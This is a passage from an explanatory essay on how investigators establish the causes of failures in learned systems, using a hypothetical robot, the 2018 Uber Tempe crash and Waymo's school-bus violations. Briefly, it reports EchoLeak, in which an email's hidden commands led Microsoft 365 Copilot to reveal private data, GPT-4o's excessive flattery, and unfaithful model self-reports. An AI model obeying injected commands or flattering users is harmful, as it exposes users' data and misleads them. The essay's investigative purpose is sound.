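# Explaining why a learned system failed: incident investigation, self-reports and automation

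## What a causal explanation of a failure must show

Incident investigation establishes what happened in an accident or near miss, and why, so that people can prevent a recurrence. Aviation has a long-settled practice for this. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), published by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, requires a final report to establish what happened, how and why. Answering "why" requires a causal explanation, which identifies the conditions that would have changed the outcome had they been different.

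Investigators now have to write such accounts for machines with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Examples include a driverless car's vision system and the language model inside an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing, running code or placing orders). Learned components make it harder to establish why a machine failed, and some also produce fluent explanations of their own conduct that may be false. Judging any of these explanations requires a standard for what an explanation must show, and most of that standard is older than machine learning.

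### A robot and a glass door

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot drives down an office corridor and hits a closed glass door. The robot has a camera, whose software labels each patch of the scene as free space or obstacle, and a lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. The camera software labels the door as free space, but the lidar detects the door's frosted band and registers an obstacle. The planner, the program that chooses the robot's path, has a rule to follow the camera when the two conflict, so the robot keeps driving.

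| Camera software labels the door as free space | Planner ranks camera above lidar | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes |

The accident is the bottom row. The but-for test involves changing one entry in that row and checking whether the last column changes too. The robot would stop if either the camera's label were corrected or the planner's rule were reversed, so both faults count as causes of the collision. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, the civil suits over injuries. Aviation guidance that ICAO cited in a 2008 working paper defines a cause in nearly the same way, as something whose removal would have prevented the occurrence or lessened the harm.

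Neither fault produces the collision alone. Each is a contributing factor, a condition that helped cause the failure but was not sufficient for it. Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigation, defines the term more loosely, as a factor whose absence would have made the accident less probable or less severe. The pilots' federation IFALPA quotes that definition in *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) and wants "contributing factors" to replace "causes" altogether. It worries that the media often read only the paragraph headed "causes" and conclude that a few easily avoided errors explain everything. That is a fair complaint about readers, but investigators must still show which conditions mattered.

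The root cause is harder to find in a table. Suppose the planner ranked the camera first because the lidar kept making the robot brake for reflections, customers complained, and an engineer changed the ranking. Nobody retested the robot at glass doors, and the company had no rule that required a retest. Several of these conditions could pass the but-for test. A root cause is the earliest or deepest condition that investigators name as the one to repair. A US Department of Energy guideline on the website of NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American power grid, defines it as the fundamental reason whose correction will prevent a recurrence. The guideline also calls it the "stopping point" of the assessment, which is the more accurate description. Nancy Leveson argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that a chain of causes has no well-defined start,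 so naming a root cause is a pragmatic choice of where to stop. She added that investigators who want someone to blame often stop when they find a suitable candidate.

### A second fault that would have been enough

Now give the door a magnetic contact that tells the robot by radio whether it is open, and let the planner drive through whenever the signal reads "open". On the day of the accident the contact is stuck and sends "open" for a shut door. That fault is sufficient by itself. All three faults are present at once, and the investigator tries out repairs:

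| Repair made before rerunning the day | Collision |
|---|---|
| none | yes |
| camera label | yes |
| planner rule | yes |
| door contact | yes |
| camera label and planner rule | yes |
| camera label and door contact | no |
| planner rule and door contact | no |

Repairing only one of the three faults does not prevent the crash, so the but-for test identifies none of them as a cause. Philosophers distinguish two ways this can happen. In overdetermination, two processes that are each sufficient for the outcome both run to completion. In pre-emption, one process produces the outcome and cuts the other off. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats these as the standard patterns in which a but-for test of one cause at a time fails.

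The textbook case of pre-emption has two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it; Billy's would have done so a moment later. Everyone wants to call Suzy's throw the cause, yet without it the bottle would still have broken. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 to handle such cases, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The analyst first writes down variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others. A condition X is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three requirements:

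1. X and the outcome both really occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, with those variables held at the values they actually had, changing X makes the outcome go away.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it passes the other two requirements.

With an empty set, the second requirement is just the but-for test. The work gets done by the freezing.

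Suppose the planner checks the door signal first and checks the camera only if that signal does not read "open". D is 1 if the contact is stuck, C is 1 if the camera label is wrong, and P is 1 if the planner ranks the camera first. G is 1 if the robot set off because of the door signal, and K is 1 if it set off because of the camera's label. H is 1 if there is a collision.

- G = D
- K = 1 if C = 1, P = 1 and G = 0; otherwise K = 0
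- H = 1 if G = 1 or K = 1

On the day of the collision, D, C and P were all 1, so G was 1 and K was 0. If we set D to 0 and recompute everything else, G drops to 0, K rises to 1, and the robot still hits the door (H = 1). But if we hold K at its actual value of 0 and then set D to 0, H becomes 0, so the stuck contact is an actual cause. The wrong camera label is not an actual cause, because G stays at 1 whatever value C takes, and no choice of frozen values changes that. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* uses the same method in a loan example, where holding an intermediate check at its actual result reveals that the applicant's gender was a cause of the decision. If the check is recomputed, changing the gender does not change the decision, and its influence stays hidden.

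To hold K at 0, an investigator has to know that K was 0, which requires a log of which branch of the planner ran.

If the planner instead acts on both routes at once, the failure is overdetermined, and the result under the 2015 definition is odder. Neither the contact nor the camera label is a cause by itself. The contact and the camera label together are a cause, and so are the contact and the planner rule, so each fault is only "part of a cause". Under the earlier versions of the definition, each fault is a cause by itself. For someone who has to fix the robot, the result about pairs seems more useful, because it matches the last two rows of the table and shows which repairs have to be made together. Halpern claims only to offer a useful definition, not to have proved any definition right. He also shows that adding variables for the mechanism can turn part of a cause into a full cause,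 so the answer depends on which variables the analyst included.

### Missing constraints

Leveson's criticism of ordinary accident analysis begins with how investigators choose an explanation. Most reconstruct a chain of events, but they can disagree about the links even when they agree on the events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", the name of the intended radio beacon, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations for the wrong entry, including a skipped cross-check between the pilots, a chart that printed R as the beacon's identifier, poor training, and the lack of any world standard for navigation databases. Logically, each fully explains the sequence, so which one an investigator picks may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

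Leveson's other example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. A worker left out a disk during pipe washing. But the company had already cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff, and Leveson judges that without that slip something else would have set off a disaster. As with the second table, repairing one fault would have done very little to prevent a failure.

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), whose basic unit is a constraint instead of an event. Constraints are limits that keep a system safe, and an accident happens when the people and machinery responsible for enforcing them, from software up to managers and regulators, fail to do so. This can happen even when every component meets its specification, as it did when NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software mistook sensor noise for touchdown. For the robot,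 the missing constraint might be "never advance on anything that the lidar registers as solid". The investigator then asks who should have imposed it, and why they did not.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the accident analysis method used with STAMP. For each person or organisation in the control structure, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context that made those actions seem reasonable, and its mistaken beliefs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair flight 5191, which took off in 2006 from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. That runway was too short for the aircraft. The entry for "failures" of the physical aircraft is "None". The crew believed they were on the right runway, and their airport diagram did not match the taxi route during construction work. The airport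 had faxed Comair a notice, but it never reached the crew's flight papers. A single tired controller was handling both tower and radar, and managers had given only verbal guidance that two people should cover these duties.

This account explains much more than "the pilots took the wrong runway", but it is harder to test, because nobody can rerun an airport with a second controller the way an engineer can rerun a planner with a different rule. "The constraint was missing" still implies the counterfactual claim that enforcing the constraint would have prevented the loss, and that claim deserves the same scrutiny as a claim about a sensor.

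*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes CAST for AI incidents, citing its earlier use on the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems, and warns that a more detailed model makes it easier to mistake a passed analysis for a safe system. CAST is designed to explain why and how a failure happened, not who caused it, but *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, points out that courts and insurers also need to know who contributed and how much.

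### When the faulty part is learned

The planner's rule is in a line of code that an engineer can find, read and change. The camera software is a neural network, which consists of layers of arithmetic that use a great many numbers called weights. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs fitted the examples, and no line in the network equates glass doors with free space. The fault may lie in the input (low sun on the glass), in the weights, in training data that contained few glass doors, or in the ordinary code around the network, which might crop the picture before the network processes it. Several of these explanations can be true together, since the training data partly determined the weights and changing any of the four might have prevented the crash.

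Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of agent incidents in a similar way. Their system factors are training data, learning method, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and surrounding software. Their contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. They add "cognitive errors" as a label for visible flaws in behaviour, such as overlooking an input, without claiming that the agent has a human-like mind.

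Two of their examples show that some causes are harder to establish than others. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt. Because a prompt is text, someone can test that explanation by deleting the suspect sentence and seeing what happens. A month earlier OpenAI had released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis, that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. If so, the failure followed the pattern in the robot's first table, and tests of one change at a time could have missed it.

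The but-for test must also account for chance in learned systems. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same input can give different outputs. A temperature setting controls how much the draws vary, and a seed fixes their sequence; Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both. A robot's vision network may give the same answer every time for identical pixels, but the pixels differ each time the robot approaches a door.

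Say an agent deletes a file it should have kept in 30 of 100 runs from the same starting point. An investigator removes a suspect sentence from its instructions and reruns the agent once, and the file survives. This is almost no evidence that the sentence mattered, because the file survives in 70 of 100 runs even with the sentence in place. The question can only be settled by resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point. If 100 runs without the sentence yield five deletions, the sentence very probably matters, although the failure can happen without it and doesn't always happen with it. Annex 13's looser wording, which requires only that removing the factor makes the accident less probable, fits this case better than the strict but-for test.

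### Changing a value inside the network

A counterfactual test changes one condition, runs the system again and checks whether the failure still happens. The condition can be a sentence in the input, a rule in the planner or a number inside the network. Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes an input, and activation patching replaces some of them with activations from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites the activations at one place with the saved ones, and observes how far the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this across the network shows where the information about the landmark is.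 *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such techniques for non-experts, describes the same design as three passes through the network, one for each of the two prompts and one for the patched run. Tools that only read activations do not intervene in this way.

For the robot, the two inputs could be photographs of the same glass door, one without a poster on it and one with. If the network labels only the second correctly, an engineer can copy activations from that run into the failing one and find the layers where this changes the label to "obstacle".

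Copying values from a good run into a bad one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore correct behaviour, while copying values from a bad run into a good one tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two parts is enough to keep the answer right, copying bad values into one part at a time has no effect, so both look irrelevant, but copying good values into one at a time reveals both. If the answer needs both parts, copying bad values into either one reveals its role, but copying good values into only one doesn't correct the answer, so that test misses both.

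Researchers have found such redundancy in real networks, where normally idle backup components take over when another component is disrupted. These backups play the same role as the stuck door contact, except that they help produce the right answer. In one study, the backup made up for only about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the original component's contribution was still detectable but looked smaller than it was.

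Patching shows less than its precision suggests, because it finds only the components that handle the difference between the two chosen inputs, not those that handle what the inputs share. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that variations in the method could lead to different conclusions, in models of up to six billion parameters. Finding a layer that flips the label also locates the fault without explaining why training left it there.

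### Evidence and checks

Investigators of a learned system can use logs, self-reports and experiments. Logs record the system's inputs, its outputs and the steps in between. Without them, investigators may be unable to determine the cause of a failure. One example is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability through which a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the email's hidden commands from a user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Even a complete log shows only the order of events, which is not enough to establish what caused the failure.

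A self-report is what a system says about why it acted, whether unprompted or in answer to a question. A logged chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, is solid evidence that the model produced those words. It is weaker evidence of why the model acted, because the text is not always faithful, meaning it does not always name the factors that produced the behaviour. People also sincerely give plausible but wrong reasons for what they did, which psychologists call confabulation.

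Of these sources, only experiments test a counterfactual directly, whether they change the input, the surrounding code or the activations. They require the model version and settings that were in use when the failure occurred, which outsiders seldom have.

Investigators can check an explanation in three ways, whatever its source. One is to test whether it predicts how the system behaves when conditions change. If low sun on glass misled the robot's camera, the robot should stop at the same door after dark but run into other sunlit glass doors.

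Another check is whether the repair that the explanation implies prevents the failure, though the result can mislead. A lower speed limit might prevent the collision whatever the camera did, so its success would not show that the sun was the cause. A correct diagnosis of the camera can also fail this check if a stuck door contact would still cause the collision after the camera is fixed.

The remaining check is whether the explanation is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Anyone who sees the robot's log will suppose that the camera missed the glass. If the robot could talk and gave the same answer, it might be right, but its answer would not be evidence of privileged access, which is an advantage in explaining itself over an observer who has the same evidence. Better evidence would come from cases where the obvious guess is wrong, such as one in which outsiders with the log blame the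 glass, the robot blames the door contact, and reruns confirm the robot's report.

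## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, traced part by part

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving software to the vehicle, a Volvo XC90 SUV, and that software was in control. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

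The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its explanation 20 months after the crash. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the software evidence. Together they trace the failure from the first radar reading up to the government of Arizona. They remain an exemplary account of what outside investigators can establish about a machine with learned components. Researchers later used the same crash to try out an automated explanation.

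### From detection to impact

The SUV had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and a ring of cameras. The software used their combined data to label each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path and planned the SUV's movements. Uber's system recorded the results of each step, so the investigators could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail.

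| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label (sensor) | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | none; not in the SUV's way | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (lidar) | static | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle (lidar) | static | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle (lidar) | along the left lane, next to the SUV's | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | switches between static and along the left lane | none |
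| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle (lidar) | static | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle (lidar) | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other (lidar) | static, partly in the SUV's lane | plan to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle (lidar) | in the SUV's lane | steering plan no longer possible; one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle (lidar) | in the SUV's lane | delay ends; audible warning; plan to slow gradually |
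| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | operator takes the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | | operator brakes |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 10 feet from the median and 350 feet ahead of the SUV. The software tracked her until the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. The SUV slowed a little near the end because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction. The data don't show whether the gradual slowdown planned for Herzberg had begun by the time the operator took the wheel.

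### How a changed label erased her path

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal was whatever an object of that kind would normally do in that place, so for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, it was to continue along the lane. The tracking history was the series of positions where the sensors had already detected the object. The history matters more for someone walking across a road, because it takes several positions to show sideways movement.

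Uber's software discarded much of that evidence. Whenever an object's label changed, the software deleted the object's tracking history and treated it as new. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. It also didn't give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

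These rules explain the wrong predictions in the table. At 4.2 seconds the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", which erased the object's history, and the software predicted that the object would stay still. By 3.9 seconds the label had lasted long enough for the software to apply a vehicle's usual goal, so it predicted that the object would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction gave the software a reason to brake, because both kept the object in the next lane, out of the SUV's path. Herzberg was actually walking across that lane towards the SUV's lane. Over the next second the label kept changing, and each change erased the history again.

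The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was already in the SUV's lane. It had just reclassified her as a bicycle, again without any tracking history, and the usual goal assigned to a bicycle in that lane was to stay in it. The software predicted the collision from her current position, without detecting that she was crossing.

The classifier, which assigned the labels, was the learned component, although the NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not describe how Uber trained the classifier. The rules about goals and history were design decisions. The changing labels would have mattered much less if the software had kept the object's earlier positions. The sensors had tracked something for more than four seconds before the software recognised an emergency, and a prediction that ignored labels could have used those positions.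 The rule about history would also have done no harm here if the classifier had settled on "pedestrian" early enough.

Even if the software had kept one wrong label for the pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it had a short tracking history and still predicted that she would travel along the lane. But those histories covered at most 0.3 seconds, so they give little evidence of what the software would have predicted from a longer one.

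### A second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control.

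The system alerted the operator only when the one-second delay ended, not when it began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report came out, incorrectly places the alert at the start of the delay.

After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed the vehicle gently. It therefore withheld hard braking when braking could only reduce the speed of impact. Braking could also build up no faster than 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the software detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable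 increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Uber later dropped the delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross anywhere. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have prevented the collision.

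This is a weaker counterfactual test than it looks, because the new version contained all of these changes and others, and its classifier got the label right. We therefore can't tell from the result whether keeping the history would have been enough with the old, unsteady labels. An engineer could find out by changing only that rule in the old software and rerunning it, but neither NTSB report describes such a run.

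### Missing safeguards

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out the command priorities with Volvo so that the factory systems could stay on.

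Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Without any driver response, the automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was traveling at 43 mph, the top of the speed range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research in Britain got a compatible result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 approached a moving dummy with a bicycle and either avoided it or hit it at a much lower speed. These results are easier to interpret than Uber's rerun because they concern a single safeguard.

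With the factory systems off, the operator was the only remaining safeguard. A camera facing her showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Streaming records showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that just before the impact she had been attending to the tablet Uber provided for noting unusual events, but according to the tablet's log, she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

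The NTSB used the road layout to assess whether an attentive operator could have stopped in time. The SUV came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of Herzberg. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react. A police test provides weaker evidence. Police drove the SUV towards an officer in dark clothing with a bicycle, at the same time of night as the crash, and the driver reported seeing the officer from 637 feet away, but that driver was going 5 mph and had every reason to expect somebody there.

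Uber had removed or neglected several checks on its operators. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each vehicle, one to watch the road and one to take notes. After the tablet made note-taking easier, Uber cut this to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Supervisors seldom reviewed video from the inward-facing cameras, and usually did so only after somebody had reported an infraction. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings. The division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It did use motorised dummies to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, although its software assigned jaywalkers no goal when predicting their paths.

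Arizona did not require companies to apply if they tested with a person in the vehicle. It had set up an oversight committee in 2015, but IEEE Spectrum reported that the committee met only twice and decided that many other states' rules stifled innovation. An analysis using Leveson's STAMP would cover much of the same ground as this upper part of the trace.

### The dispute over the probable cause

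The NTSB named as probable cause "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed what had contributed:

- Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", its "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and its "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency", which the board put down to an "inadequate safety culture";
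- "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk";
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. The board called Herzberg impaired because her blood contained methamphetamine. The board's list of causes does not include the driving software as a separate item.

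In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, a human-factors writer who has served as an expert witness, agrees with almost all of the board's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. The board had found that people are very poor at watching for failures in automation and get worse as the automation gets more reliable. It had described this operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency. She had driven the route dozens of times without trouble, and Uber had left her to do it alone. Green therefore regards her inattention as a predictable result of how Uber designed its tests, and Uber had far more time and knowledge than she did to prevent the crash.

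He suspects that the board followed a tradition of giving the title "probable cause" to whatever came last before the accident. On that criterion Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure would qualify as well, yet the board listed the first only as a contributing factor and omitted the second. (Green quotes an exclamation about complacency as the board's own. It comes from a concurring statement by the vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, but the main report supports the same point.)

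Green also thinks that very few supervisors of such a vehicle would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been watching the road, given her dark clothes, the low light and the unexpected place. If so, the operator's distraction fails the but-for test and was not a cause. His claim is hard to reconcile with the board's estimate of two to four seconds, or with its investigators' finding that the street was much better lit than the video suggests. He does have a point, though, because the board's estimate was for an attentive driver, and someone who has sat through dozens of uneventful laps may react more slowly even with their eyes on the road, which nobody tested.

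There is a reasonable case for the board's choice. Complacency explains attention that drifts, but the operator's account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the SUV reached a public road, and Uber banned phone use at the wheel. Earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, which the board called "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Her role also differed from everyone else's because developers expect software at this stage to make mistakes, and Uber relied on the person watching the road to deal with them.

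Still, an attentive operator, Volvo's emergency braking and the later software would each probably have prevented the death. As in the first version of the robot and the glass door, where either repair was enough, the but-for test gives no reason to call any one fault, including the operator's inattention, the cause and the rest contributing factors.

The recommendations show more clearly what the board wanted fixed. All six went to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, opened its final meeting on the crash by calling the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", as IndustryWeek reported in *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The trade publication ISHN concluded that the board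 mainly blamed Uber's safety culture. On that evidence, the board saw the root causes in safety management and oversight, though its formal wording hides this. Green is right about the label, but he dismisses the operator's part too much.

### What the trace required and what it left out

The investigation depended on recordings of the software's intermediate outputs. If Uber had saved only video and speed, investigators would have known that the SUV failed to brake, but not that its software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle, discarded its record of her movements and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor data at the investigators' request, and they used it to build the timeline.

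The investigators also needed people who understood the machine. The NTSB's automation report was the work of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. According to The Nation Thailand, Uber's head of safety for self-driving said the company had given the board complete access to information about its technology.

This cooperation made the investigation less independent. The investigators checked Uber's data on the vehicle's motion against Volvo's recorders, and the two agreed. But Volvo's recorders did not store labels or predicted paths, so the most important columns of the timeline come from Uber's data alone. Uber also ran the simulation of its own repair.

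Neither report explains why the classifier kept switching Herzberg's label between vehicle, bicycle and "other". The NTSB says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. The final report describes how the software predicted paths for people it had labelled pedestrians away from crosswalks, so it must have been able to label them there. Yet one sentence in the same report seems to attribute the software's failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk, and IEEE Spectrum reported that the software could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. The missing crosswalk explains only why the software would not have given a pedestrian there a crossing goal.

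The labels may have changed because a person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side, has some of the shape of both a pedestrian and a cyclist. Uber's training data may also have contained few examples of this. Investigators could have tested the first explanation by deleting the bicycle from the recorded lidar data and running the classifier again, and the second by searching the training data. The reports mention neither test. The board could reasonably stop there, since it expected classifiers to make mistakes and wanted safeguards that would work when they did. An engineer trying to repair the classifier would need to know the cause in order to predict which other people or objects would make the labels change.

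## Waymo and stopped school buses: a diagnosis tested by its repair

Uber tested its repaired software on a recording of the Tempe crash, whereas Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, ended up testing a repair on public roads. In November 2025 Waymo updated its whole fleet because its cars had been driving past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, but some of the cars did so again after the update.

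Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. These are flashing red lights and "stop arms", signs that swing out from the side of the bus.

### The violations, the fix and the recall

Atlanta's school district reported six violations by Waymo cars between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A local television station broadcast video of one of them, and on 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) dates that incident to 22 September. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and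 down the other side past the stop arm. ConsumerAffairs's *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's first explanation, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five of them came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. Those five are poor evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some cars may have been running the old version. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

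On 24 November Tanya Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall. On 10 December Waymo filed recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a formality by then because Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them.

The violations continued, and Austin's count reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB, which had also investigated the Tempe crash, opened an investigation on 23 January. It later added a 25 March violation to that investigation, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The NTSB has published only a preliminary report, and its investigation was still open in November 2026.

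On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA's filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025, as quoted by the blog Bot Mutiny in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

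### The cause Waymo gave

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

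The old features and the new predictions were both contributing factors, like the camera label and the planner rule in the robot's collision with the glass door. Waymo's fix changed the priorities so that staying put for a school bus with its signals on ranked above clearing the way. The filing does not mention reversing the new prediction method, and fixing this fault did not require it. The filing also does not specify whether the new method was a learned component.

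The timing supports Waymo's account. Its cars passed school buses at a higher rate after the release, and its engineers found the fault in October while analysing that increase. Waymo also reports that it validated the fix before installing it, though it does not describe the test.

But this fault could not have caused all the violations. Atlanta's began in May, three months before the release existed. Austin's count starts with the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, and most of the fleet did not get the release until several weeks later. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the company told NPR the software issue had "contributed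 to" the incidents. The fault may not explain even the Atlanta event that started the federal investigation. Waymo dates the first known case to the same day, but it names no city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas the Atlanta car stopped.

### The car that stopped and asked

The best-documented violation after the fix happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video. A bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two lanes each way, and children were boarding. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

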